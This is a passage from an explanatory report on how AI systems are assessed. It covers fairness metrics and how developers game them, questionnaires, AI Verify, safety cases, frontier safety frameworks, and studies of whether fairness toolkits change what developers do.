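| Input | Decision records, test items or access to the model | Answers, documents and interviews |
| Output | Numbers, charts and lists of failures | A completed document, a list of gaps, a risk level or a certificate |
| Repeatability | High if the data, version and settings stay the same; lower for language models | Depends on the assessor, and researchers have seldom measured it |
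| Cost | Low for each rerun; labelled data and human graders can be expensive | Staff time on every project, plus fees for outside reviewers |
| Skill needed | Programming and statistics | Knowledge of the law, the organisation and the people affected |
| Stage of use | Once there is data or a model to test | Any stage, including before anyone writes code |
| What escapes it | Whether the system should exist, who is responsible, and harms that leave no data | Faults that nobody measured, and false answers that nobody checks |
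| How people game it | Tuning the model to the test, or choosing a flattering metric | Copying stock answers, or describing the system too narrowly |

Tuning to a metric can produce misleading results even when every figure is reported accurately. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true gap of 5 percentage points between two groups, and measures each gap with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will average about 1.3 points. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, a test on new records would probably show a gap of about 5 points.

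Gaming a form takes less skill than gaming a code-based tool. Officials can paste the same paragraph into several answers, as they did in Canada's unemployment assessment. An outside reviewer who asks for the records behind each answer has a good chance of noticing.

### One hiring system, two examinations

Suppose a company wants to shortlist applicants for its call centres using a model trained on personnel records to predict who will stay for at least two years. The company tests the model on the original applications of 1,300 recruits who did stay that long and whose records were held out of the training data. The table shows how many of them the model would have shortlisted.

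| | Under 45 | 45 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 370 of 500 (74%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |
| Women | 430 of 500 (86%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |
| Both | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 1,040 of 1,300 (80%) |

The true positive rate is 80% for men, for women, for younger recruits and for older ones, so a toolkit that compares one attribute at a time would show equal rates. Comparing combinations of sex and age shows that the model would have missed half the women aged 45 and over. Kaye and Dixon note that researchers call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering". The group has only 100 members, but the margin of error is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 30 points. A questionnaire alone could not have exposed the problem. A manager asked whether the company had tested for bias by sex and age could truthfully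 have answered yes.

A procedural assessment finds faults that the test data does not record. The assessor asks what happens if the software misreads an application, and learns that rejected applicants get an automatic email they cannot reply to and have no other way to appeal.

The assessor then asks why the model predicts length of stay. The company chose that target because it was easy to count from payroll records, although its managers want people who deal well with customers. The data label an excellent employee who left after 18 months a failure and a poor one who stayed a success, and the toolkit used those labels as ground truth.

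Both examinations can miss a fault that arises across several employers. Suppose ten employers buy the same model, which wrongly rejects 20% of suitable applicants. If the errors were independent, a suitable person who applied to all ten would have about a one in ten million chance of being rejected by all of them. If the model gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, and its assessment covers only its own project. A regulator could find the problem by comparing records from several employers.

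### How each family depends on the other

Someone had to request the comparison that exposed the subgroup fault, and someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. Suppose the company blocks a release if any group's true positive rate falls more than 10 percentage points below the average. The model passes if the groups are men and women, but fails if they also include women aged 45 and over. Software can apply either definition of a group, but managers must choose one, preferably before they see the results.

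They also have to act on the failure. An analyst might use an explanation method and find that the model penalises gaps in employment, which affects women who took years out to raise children. The company could remove that feature and test again, have recruiters read the rejected applications, or abandon the model. It cannot tell from the metric alone which of these is worth doing.

Procedures also depend on measurements. An answer such as "we monitor the system for bias" is weak evidence without a dated test report that gives the groups tested, sample sizes and limits.

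A team should also settle what the model will predict before it pays for extensive testing. If the company switches from predicting length of stay to predicting customer ratings, it has to discard every figure in the table, because different recruits would count as successes.

### Procedures that recommend unsuitable metrics

A procedure can also point its users to the wrong measurement. In their 2023 review for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon looked at more than 30 items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They counted a tool as problematic if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure based on the four-fifths rule from US hiring. Seven of the 18 tools (39%) did.

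Chile's standard tender terms mentioned LIME, and a policy paper from the Indian government body NITI Aayog mentioned both LIME and SHAP. A handbook from the Inter-American Development Bank covered Shapley values in detail. The US Government Accountability Office cited AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance, and AI Verify used both that toolkit and SHAP. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's fairness method referred to the four-fifths rule and to two toolkits. The seventh was the OECD catalogue, which counted as one tool although 15 of its entries included such measures. (Elsewhere the review gives the number as at least 12.)

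The 39% figure overstates how often these tools gave bad advice, because a bare mention was enough for a tool to be counted. The Monetary Authority's materials counted even though one of its documents warned that explanation methods may themselves introduce bias. Naming AI Fairness 360 also counted because one of its mitigation methods draws on research based on the four-fifths rule, although most of the toolkit's metrics do not depend on that rule. The concern is still reasonable, since a lender in another country that copies an 80% limit from US hiring guidance has no particular reason to think it suits loans.

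The OECD largely accepted the criticism. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reports that Karine Perset, who leads its working party on AI governance, agreed with the concerns. She said the OECD could not vet every tool but was working on a way for people to report problems.

Singapore's later guidance only partly addresses the criticism. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* still suggests Aequitas for help in choosing a metric and lists "disparate impact". However, this is one of ten options for classification, and the company must document how it chose a metric that suits the system's purpose. The World Privacy Forum has continued to call for a repeatable way to test governance tools.

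### AI Verify

AI Verify is the most developed government-backed attempt to combine process checks with software tests. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released it in 2022 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The online checklist in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks under 11 principles, including 17 for safety, six for fairness and one for explainability. Each check lists an outcome, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would show the company followed the process. The company marks each check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

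The company would choose a fairness metric for the hiring model, measure how error rates differ between groups, and attach the results as evidence. Under other checks, it would consult affected communities, where feasible, about what fairness means and watch for breaches of its fairness limits after launch. AI Verify could therefore reveal both the subgroup error and the lack of a way to appeal.

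It could also miss them. The company could still test sex and age separately. Recourse is one of six processes under a single check, and the matching evidence list includes a "mechanism for resource", apparently a misprint for "recourse". A company with a good acceptable-use policy but no appeals process could easily mark that check "Yes".

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) adds tests for products built on language models. It covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Testers first judge the application's output as a whole, then test components such as its filters or standing instructions to find where a fault arises.

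Suppose the company replaces its hiring model with a language model that reads CVs. IMDA recommends two tests for biased decisions. Parity testing compares results across groups. Perturbation testing changes one attribute, such as a man's name to a woman's, and checks whether the decision changes. If, in 500 pairs of CVs, the model rejects only the woman in 33 pairs and only the man in seven, the woman's name reduces selections by a net 26, or 5.2 percentage points. A parity test cannot separate that effect from differences in qualifications. But changing names would not reveal a penalty for employment gaps, so the company needs both tests.

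IMDA offers no standard benchmark for biased decisions because what counts as fair depends on the use. It also leaves each organisation to set its own safety thresholds. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that Project Moonshot, open-source software from IMDA's partner, runs tests from the kit and gives a grade from A to E. The organisation still has to decide whether the grade is good enough, since a B might be acceptable for a shop's chatbot but not in a hospital.

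Singapore's 2025 testing pilot showed how much of this work requires judgement. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to test content safety in products for outside users. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and AI had to create it. The organisations were most interested in accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to their use case, and content safety. Almost all the applications were already in production, so the tests came too late to influence the decision to build them.

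Singapore is now trying to standardise both AI tests and the firms that run them. It has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The AI Verify Foundation has also accredited a first group of testing firms for technical competence, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing.

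### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The nuclear and offshore oil industries have long used safety cases. Zhou and Chen would replace ALTAI's yes-or-no questions with an assurance case, which is the same kind of argument. Its author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with test results, records or expert judgement.

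Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not give dangerous help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Tests show that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer therefore also claims that staff close any account after five blocked requests. This lowers the chance to about 5% for an attacker with one account.

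An attacker who can open 20 accounts is back at 63%, so the argument must also include a claim about identity checks. The filter's measured accuracy is the same throughout, but the protection it provides depends on what the company does about blocked requests and new accounts.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments that developers of advanced AI could use in a safety case: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the system would behave well despite being able to cause harm, and credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument relies heavily on capability tests and becomes harder to make as models improve.

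A safety case can be as uninformative as a badly completed questionnaire if the people who write it assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Assigning independent reviewers to find flaws in the argument is a partial remedy.

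### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models also publish frameworks that link test results to required safeguards. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own. Details vary and the companies revise them, but the basic mechanism is as follows:

1. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
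2. It tests new models for that capability, ideally with good tools and without safeguards that would hide what the model can do.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply stronger safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.
4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, sometimes on the basis of a safety case.

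The treatment of uncertain results matters. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A vague threshold weakens the link between test and safeguard, because the company can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's threshold for biological risk was vague.

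Companies also write and revise their own frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause keeps a cautious company from falling behind, but makes that company's safeguards depend partly on what its least cautious competitor does.

### Computing trust from ethical requirements

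Papademas and colleagues propose combining ethical requirements and algorithms in one calculation. They start from ALTAI's seven requirements and draw a graph that links each requirement to its aspects, such as accuracy, and to parts of the AI system. An arrow from one item to another means the first relies on the second.

They then apply PageRank, the method Google's founders developed to rank web pages, which gives an item a high score if other high-scoring items point to it. A variant called TrustRank starts from a set of items that people have already judged trustworthy. It repeatedly updates each item's score:

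TR(p) = (1 − α) × S(p) + α × Σ TR(q)/L(q)

Here S(p) is 1 if item p is in the trusted set and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every item q that points to p, and L(q) is the number of arrows leaving q. The setting α, usually 0.85 in PageRank, controls how much weight the arrows receive. The scores are rescaled to add up to 1.

The aim is to make self-assessment less subjective, but the assessor still chooses the items, the arrows and the trusted set. In one of the paper's invented examples, "Accuracy" scores 0.1848 when the trusted set consists of accuracy and reliability, but zero when general safety replaces accuracy. No arrow leads to "Accuracy", so its score depends entirely on whether the assessor included it in the trusted set at the start, not on any measurement of accuracy.

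Because the scores add up to 1, they are also unsuitable for comparing systems. If every part of a system became less reliable, the scores would stay the same unless someone changed the graph. In the hiring example, fairness could get the same score whether the model missed 5% of older women or 50%. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked detailed data on real systems and that connections alone cannot fully capture trustworthiness.

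The graph may be more useful for planning tests. A part with a high PageRank and a low TrustRank is central to the system but poorly connected to anything the assessor trusts. Papademas and colleagues recommend monitoring such parts, and a team with a limited budget could reasonably test them first.

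## Experiments on whether the instruments change what developers do

An assessment that reveals a fault helps only if developers respond to it, and researchers have seldom tested whether they do. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most reported usability studies in which a few people tried a tool in a laboratory and described the experience. Nearly two-thirds of the tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of any check. A review of 161 studies of industry practice found only two controlled experiments.

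Small usability studies are still common. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, from September 2026, had five people try a fairness assessment tool. Four wanted a clearer home page. Three looked at the overall score first and opened the individual metrics only if that score was low, so they would miss a serious error in one small group. These findings help a designer improve the tool, but they cannot show whether its users build fairer models.

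To show that a tool is effective, researchers have to show that it caused the intended change, which for a datasheet might be less misuse of the data. Comparing a company before and after it adopts datasheets would not show this, because the company might also have hired a privacy team that year. Researchers usually solve this problem by giving the tool to some people at random and comparing them with the rest. They run such trials in schools and hospitals, which are also complicated settings.

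### Four outcomes

The experiments differ in how far they follow a developer's response. Take the invented hiring model that missed half the suitable women aged 45 and over. A tool could have four effects:

- Noticing a problem: the developer sees that the model misses these women.
- Stating an intention: the developer says that they would delay the release.
- Changing the code: the developer removes the feature that penalises gaps in employment.
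- Improving the system: on new records, the model misses fewer of these women and does not get worse for other people.

A tool that helps developers notice faults can have a smaller effect on whether they improve the model. Suppose 40% of developers notice a fault unaided and 60% notice it with a tool. If half of those who notice it change the model, and half of those changes work, the share of improved models rises only from 10% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about 95 developers in each group when measuring noticing and about 680 when measuring improved models. This is one reason experiments tend to measure whether developers notice faults and not what happens afterward.

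### Noticing a problem

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave machine learning engineers an unfamiliar set of training data for face recognition and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some received a datasheet covering the seven groups of questions that Gebru and colleagues proposed. These engineers noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without a datasheet. They also relied heavily on the datasheet to work out the details of a problem, such as whom it might affect and what they could do about it.

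This is good evidence that a datasheet can help its readers. The study did not test whether writing a datasheet makes the creators of a dataset more careful, as supporters also expect. Thinking aloud may have made the participants more reflective than they would be at work, though it should have affected both groups. An engineer who notices that the people in the photographs never gave consent may still train the model on them.

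Another problem with procedural instruments is that many developers do not care to fill them in. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* that earlier studies mostly recruited people who already cared about responsible AI (RAI). They advertised their own experiment as a study of model evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI, but five of the 29 practitioners who took part turned out to be advocates of it.

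Each participant filled in two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template for a project of their own. They did the first section without help and the second with stories from a language model about harms their system might cause. Some participants, chosen at random, got ordinary stories from a single prompt. The others got "sticky" stories, which a longer process had made concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, maintenance software learns that a disabled worker's lift is rarely used and delays its repairs until the lift breaks down with him inside.

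| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Judging by the averages, the 16 people with sticky stories added 22 new categories of harm in total and the 13 with ordinary stories added four, a large difference for such a small study. One participant who worked on code generation had called the field's societal harms very low and listed none in the first section. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that the system might work less well on code written by people who do not use English.

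People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as people with ordinary ones, a smaller difference than the tenfold figure in the paper's introduction suggests. They had also been quicker on the first section, which exaggerates their increase between sections. Some of the extra time may have gone on reading, since participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes going through five. Because everyone did the section without stories first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of having any story from the effect of practice, but this does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of story.

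A longer list of harms is not necessarily a better one. The sticky stories were somewhat less relevant to the participants' systems than the ordinary ones (89% against 98%, as rated by a language model), because some were too dramatic. Time a team spends on a far-fetched harm is time it can't spend on a likely one, so a count of harms can mislead unless someone also checks how many are realistic.

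Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants to ask what they had done since, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking labels more strictly. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported little beyond vague plans. These replies are encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked the reported changes.

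A gentler approach is to prompt developers inside the software they already use. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension for JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write code, that nudges developers to complete and update the model card, especially the sections on ethics. Nahar and colleagues doubt that nudges change behaviour for long. In any case, the extension prompts developers to document a model, and they can describe its bias fully and accurately without reducing it.

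### Stating an intention

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, says that its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known negative result, from a test of whether the code changed the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

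The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that programmers had posted online or on an earlier study of business ethics. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

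McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or for professionals. The result held when they left out the two students who had apparently not read the code.

One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would write such software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) who did not see it. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, so a large benefit from the code on this dilemma is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

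Other features of the design also made an effect hard to find. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students in the control group chose to stay late at the office rather than take company data home on a personal drive. The experiment also measured intentions rather than behavior, and a developer who promises in a questionnaire to refuse an order may still obey it under pressure from a manager.

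Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate after the questionnaire, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This side finding fits the later results on stories, and McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from a code. But students were not randomly assigned to know about Dieselgate, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Recognising the scandal also reveals the right answer to that dilemma, and may not help with an unfamiliar one.

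### Changing the code and improving the system

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) went further than the other experiments by measuring the models that people built. The researchers recruited about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, while 60 were more experienced freelancers.

Every engineer had to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. The data came from an OECD survey of adult skills. The engineers trained their models on one sample and predicted scores for 20,000 other people. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure each model's errors for men and for women. They also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for sex, to see whether a model predicted different scores for them.

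Cowgill and colleagues assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical warning that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The same warning, and a plain-language paper on correcting for an unrepresentative sample |

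Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the biased sample as people who fit stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A model trained on it would learn too little about everyone else. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each group. They registered the trial before it finished, under a slightly different title.

Better data reduced bias the most. About one-third of its benefit came through effort, because engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. The four-page summary of the results gives no other effect sizes, only the directions of the effects.

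The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. The distinction matters for fairness. Suppose the models underestimate women's scores by 10 points on average, and their errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15. The mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the average error plus the variance:

10² + 15² = 325

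If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 10, the mean squared error falls to 200. The models are then much more accurate by this measure, yet they still underestimate women by 10 points. A company that tracked only accuracy would think the reminder had worked.

The technical guidance had mixed results. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow it, which led to worse algorithms than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the harm because the guidance was assigned at random but understanding was not. Those who understood it may have been better engineers who would have built better models anyway. The relevant figure for a manager deciding whether to circulate such a paper is the average effect on everyone who receives it.

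The experiment also tested a popular alternative to tools, changing who writes the code. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms. But two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed-gender pair improved accuracy.

These results may not carry over to companies. The bootcamp students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and the trial reached only 60 of the planned 200 freelancers. More importantly, the researchers graded every model on a representative sample, so engineers who corrected the bias could expect a better mark. Developers at work often test a model on records with the same bias as the training data. Correcting the bias would then make the model appear less accurate, which would give developers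 a reason not to correct it.

### Why these results say little about toolkits

| | Noticing | Intention | Code | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd: datasheet | Earlier and more often | | | |
| Nahar and colleagues: sticky stories | More categories of harm | | Changes reported by a few participants | |
| McNamara and colleagues: code of ethics | | No effect found | | |
| Cowgill and colleagues: reminder | | | | More accurate, mainly through lower variance |
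| Cowgill and colleagues: guidance | | | Most did not follow it | Less bias among those who understood it |

None of these experiments gave a fairness toolkit to some developers and withheld it from others. The ACM code's failure to change intentions and the reminder's success are both weak evidence about the effect of toolkits, which work differently. A code of ethics appeals to developers' values, and a reminder alerts them to a possible problem, but neither shows whether a particular model has that problem. With Fairlearn, a developer could see that the true positive rate is 50% for one group and 80% for everyone, and then use the toolkit to adjust the model. A developer who ignores a general warning might respond to that number.

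The guidance in Cowgill's experiment is the closest comparison to a toolkit, since it described technical methods for reducing bias. However, engineers had to implement these methods themselves, which a toolkit does for them. Far more people might use a correction that takes one line of code. But a toolkit also makes it easier to apply a method without understanding it, and so to equalise the wrong metric. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

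Most studies that do involve toolkits have not tested whether having one changes what developers do. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020), people with one to seven years' experience of machine learning reviewed bias reports in two prototype tools. All of them used both, so the study could compare ways of displaying bias but could not measure the effect of having a tool.

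*D-BIAS* (2022) compared a new tool, which uses a causal model of the data to help people find and reduce bias, with a simpler one based on IBM's AI Fairness 360. Participants, mostly computer science students, used both in random order on a standard income dataset. They then rated the tools on five-point scales for qualities such as trust and accountability. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a thesis that includes the same study, explains that the researchers set the simpler tool's fairness and accuracy results to match the best that D-BIAS had achieved. This was a sensible way to isolate people's experience of the tools, but it meant the experiment could not show whether either one produced a fairer model.

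### A trial that would test a toolkit

Cowgill's design could test a toolkit with only modest changes. Researchers could randomly assign 400 developers to four equal groups and ask them all to build the hiring model. The first group would use its normal software. The second would also get a reminder about bias, and the third would get the reminder, Fairlearn and an hour's training. The fourth would get all of this and a rule that no model may go forward if its true positive rate for any demographic group is more than 10 percentage points below the average. Comparing the third and fourth groups would show what a procedure like this rule adds to the software.

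The researchers would plant different faults in the data. Some developers would get an unrepresentative sample, some would get data that leads to errors only for older women, and others would get a badly chosen target, such as length of stay. Reassuring metrics from Fairlearn might even make developers less likely to question the target. A few developers should get data with no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

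Each of the four outcomes needs its own measurement:

- Noticing: what developers write in their working notes, before anyone asks them about bias.
- Intention: what they recommend to an imaginary manager.
- Code: the differences between their first and final versions.
- System: error rates for each group on a large representative sample that the developers never see.

The researchers should choose the main fairness metric in advance and hide it from the developers, because a developer with a toolkit could tune the model to that number. They should report each group's rates as well as the gap, to catch any levelling down. The results should include everyone offered the toolkit, even those who never opened it. To imitate working conditions, the researchers could reward half the developers in each arm of the experiment for accuracy on records with the same bias as the training data.

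Suppose the gap between groups averages 15 percentage points without help and varies between developers with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 developers in each arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 4 points. Detecting a reduction of 2 points would take about 390 developers in each arm.

A contest still cannot show whether developers keep using a toolkit when a deadline approaches. A company that plans to introduce a toolkit could find out by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its teams in January and to the rest in July. Independent testers would then measure the models that both groups released before July. With 40 teams and the same variation as before, the company could reliably detect only a reduction of about 9 points or more, so several companies would have to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

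The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse helps people use such evidence by judging evaluations of teaching methods against a common standard and publishing its verdicts. Berman and colleagues recommend that researchers in responsible AI learn from it. They want the whole field to share the work, because few toolmakers could afford a large trial alone. They also note that many of the goals do not yet have accepted measures, so researchers would have to agree on what counts as an improvement before comparing tools.

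## How practitioners use the instruments at work

Developers at work choose their own tools, use them under deadlines and answer to managers. The experiments mostly left out these conditions, which researchers study by interviewing and surveying practitioners and watching them use an instrument. These studies provide good evidence of how people make mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so or whether the finished system is any better.

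### What 161 studies report

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases and followed citations in both directions. Two team members took notes on the papers, and the whole team helped sort the notes into themes. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 papers, and 28 papers used surveys. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them as they go.

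Papers from before 2023 often describe developers who had never heard of fairness toolkits. Testing for bias depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. In papers from 2023 onward, participants more often described established tests, specialist jobs and company checklists, and many used toolkits such as Fairlearn. Some had performance targets that included documentation.

Part of this rise may come from a change in whom researchers interviewed. In many early studies, researchers introduced participants to a tool, while in some later ones they interviewed specialists in AI fairness. Suppose toolkit use stays constant at 60% among specialists and 10% among other developers. Increasing the share of specialists among participants from a fifth to three-fifths would still raise the measured rate of use from 20% to 40%.

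One study that Deng and colleagues cite avoids this problem because it interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought that people around them were taking AI ethics more seriously than before. This supports the claim that awareness has risen, but awareness is easier to acquire than a working test procedure.

The obstacles changed less. More than 120 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI less priority than other development work, and more than 120 reported that practitioners lacked the necessary knowledge. Teams were short of staff, had little time for testing before a launch, and met resistance from managers when a problem would cost money or cause a delay. Startups had even less capacity for this work. These are counts of papers that mention a problem, so they do not show what share of companies has it.

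Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft created Fairlearn and other instruments that the review covers. The review gives obstacles at least as much space as progress, so it does not read like advertising. A more practical concern is that members of the review team also co-wrote most of the studies described below, so the review is not independent confirmation of them.

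The evidence is also mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give two conflicting figures for the share of papers that included participants from the United States, about 80% and 38.42%, and report that only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns predictive models, so it may not apply to teams that build products on language models. The review lists companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic among those that researchers still need to study.

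### Mistakes with fairness toolkits

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes 11 practitioners who thought aloud while they worked on a realistic task with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Some tried to prevent bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, which seldom works because other columns carry much of the same information. Suppose 10% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have a gap in their employment, and a model rejects everyone with a gap and accepts everyone else. It will select 90% of the men and 60% of the women, even though sex isn't one of its inputs. A developer who has deleted the column can't use the toolkit to measure this difference.

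Participants also reshaped the problem to suit the toolkit, which can hide a disparity. For example, a hospital's model might predict a wait of about 10 days for one group of patients and 25 days for another. To use metrics designed for yes-or-no predictions, a developer could recode the output as "seen within 30 days". Both groups would then score 100%, and the toolkit would report no difference. Other participants copied the toolkit's example code, which saves time but can carry over a metric chosen for a different problem.

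In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 before. The other ten did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one, and then did a similar task with it.

Some participants ran every metric in the toolkit without considering what each one meant, and accepted the model if a few arbitrarily chosen values looked good. Six of the ten beginners did this, as did four of the nine people with some experience of fairness work and two of the 11 with the most. Developers who run every metric still have to choose between them, because the results can conflict. The screening model in the earlier worked example passed equal opportunity and predictive parity but failed equalised odds and the four-fifths rule, so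 a developer with no reason to prefer one metric could accept the model based on whichever one it passed.

The toolkits also did some good. The beginners rarely thought about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they discussed how their models' outputs could be unfair and what they might do about it. They thought no more than before about harms outside the toolkit's scope, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all.

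Some of the improvement may have come from discussion rather than the tutorial, because the researchers had also spent part of the interview asking about harms. One participant said that the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. A comparison group that had the discussion but no tutorial would have separated the two effects.

How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. All ten participants who had learned through contact with researchers or multidisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the application. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. People who seek out such contacts may already be more careful, but a company introducing a toolkit could reasonably pair new users with an experienced colleague as well as give them a tutorial.

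### Trust in explanation plots

People can misread the charts that explanation tools produce and still find them informative. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and plots that explained the model. Some used SHAP, and others used InterpretML, a library whose models are simple enough to plot directly, one feature at a time.

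The researchers had built common problems into the exercise. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model predict unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. They then asked questions that should have led participants to each problem, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
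|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 used to predict current incomes | 10 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns, which splits its apparent importance | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

Participants noticed between two and three of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at age 38, admitted not knowing what caused it, and concluded that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

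Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them, chosen at random, plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the plots were supposed to help people decide whether to deploy the model, and the rearrangement had no detectable effect on ratings of its readiness for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably, and many relied on the model's accuracy figures or on their own intuition. People might be more careful with a real product, since a survey rating has no real consequences.

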